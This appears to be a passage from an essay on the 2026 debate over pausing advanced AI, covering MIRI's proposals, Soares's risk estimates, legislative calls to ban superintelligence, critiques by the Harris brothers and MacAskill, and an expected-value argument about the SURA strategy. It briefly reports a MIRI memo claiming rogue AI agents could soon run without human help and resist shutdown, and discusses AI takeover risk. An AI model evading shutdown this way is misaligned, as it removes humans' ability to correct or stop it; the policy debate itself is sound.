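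In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) urged readers to act on the warning signs immediately. According to Life.ru's *Шансы пережить эпоху ИИ — меньше 50%?*, which relays a Business Insider report, he puts the risk of extinction within ten years above 50%. He wants governments to stop the training of the strongest general systems and to encourage AI for particular jobs, such as finding cancer treatments or making self-driving cars safer. His figure is lower than the 95% to 99% that Alexander attributed to MIRI, but the two are compatible, because his estimate allows for the possibility that people decide not to build superintelligence, while the book's thesis concerns what happens if they do.

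Later that autumn, a MIRI newsletter opened with the claim that "the global conversation on AI has begun". Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed a statement by Scher on MIRI's behalf. MIRI also published a memo arguing that rogue AI agents will probably soon be able to run without human help, so that nobody could simply shut them down. The October version of its memo on China collects statements by the Chinese government and prominent figures in favour of international cooperation on AI.

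Politicians began to make similar demands. Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Representative Yassamin Ansari says that Congress must pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and that this cannot wait until 2027. MIRI does not deserve all the credit, since Hinton, Coxon and the AI companies' own agents also did a great deal to alarm people. MIRI now says on its website that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency".

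### Whether governments could do it

Critics of MIRI's plan disagree about which part of it fails. Against Moloch's *AI Radar #27* calls the plan "draconian", but traces the disagreement to a question of fact, because people who do not expect AGI see no reason for such measures. Other critics expect very powerful AI but think MIRI is asking for the wrong thing.

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the US government on AI through their company Gladstone AI, belong to the second group. They told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that a treaty is "a non-starter" because two-thirds of the Senate would have to ratify it. They expect the American and Chinese presidents to negotiate directly after an AI disaster, perhaps a month-long blackout that kills two million people. They also warned that nobody yet has the technology to verify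 that China has stopped. Jeremie Harris disagreed with Yudkowsky about mentioning airstrikes, saying that "certain things don’t have to be said".

This is a serious objection to a formal treaty, but less so to MIRI's broader aim. Two presidents can make a deal without the Senate, though the next president could abandon it just as easily. MIRI's governance team already works on the missing verification technology, and in 2024 Bourgon allowed for a disaster that changes policymakers' minds. The larger difference is that the Harris brothers count on such a warning, while MIRI does not and thinks one might come too late.

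Bourgon has also tried to counter the feeling that restraint is impossible. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, he discussed what chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and the genetic engineering of human embryos can teach about holding a technology back, and whether resignation is part of the danger. These precedents only partly support his case, because the chemical weapons that governments gave up had limited military use, while AI could bring them enormous wealth as well as power.

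The philosopher William MacAskill made a different objection when the book came out. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes him as putting the risk of an AI takeover at perhaps 1% to 40% and recommending "everything and the kitchen sink", meaning many technical and political measures that each help a little. Duleba's 2024 argument is MIRI's best answer, since she expected legislatures to produce a long list of modest measures and then weaken them. But she assumes that modest measures cannot add up to enough, which MacAskill denies.

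In November 2026 a similar dispute divided supporters of a global pause. Alexander criticised a strategy he called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", in which safety-minded companies, employees and countries stop immediately, whatever their rivals do. He thought this might help bring about a global pause, but that if no pause came it would hurt everyone's chances, because the people most worried about safety would no longer be in the companies. Mowshowitz disagreed in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, arguing that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. Soares had said years earlier that any one company could do good by pausing, even if the others did not.

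Much of this dispute depends on how likely people are to survive without a pause. Suppose a strategy of quitting and raising the alarm increases the chance of a global pause from 10% to 15%, and that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving if there is one. Suppose also that without a pause, the strategy lowers the chance of survival from 40% to 35%. The overall chance then falls from

0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 40% = 44%

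to about 42%, and Alexander is right to object. Somebody who shares MIRI's view might think that survival without a pause has only a 2% chance, and that the strategy halves it to 1%. For that person, the overall chance rises from about 10% to about 13%. Both would be reasoning correctly from the same political forecast, so better polling or a friendlier Congress would not bring them together. They would have to agree about whether alignment can succeed under pressure, which is the question MIRI stopped trying to answer for itself in 2020.
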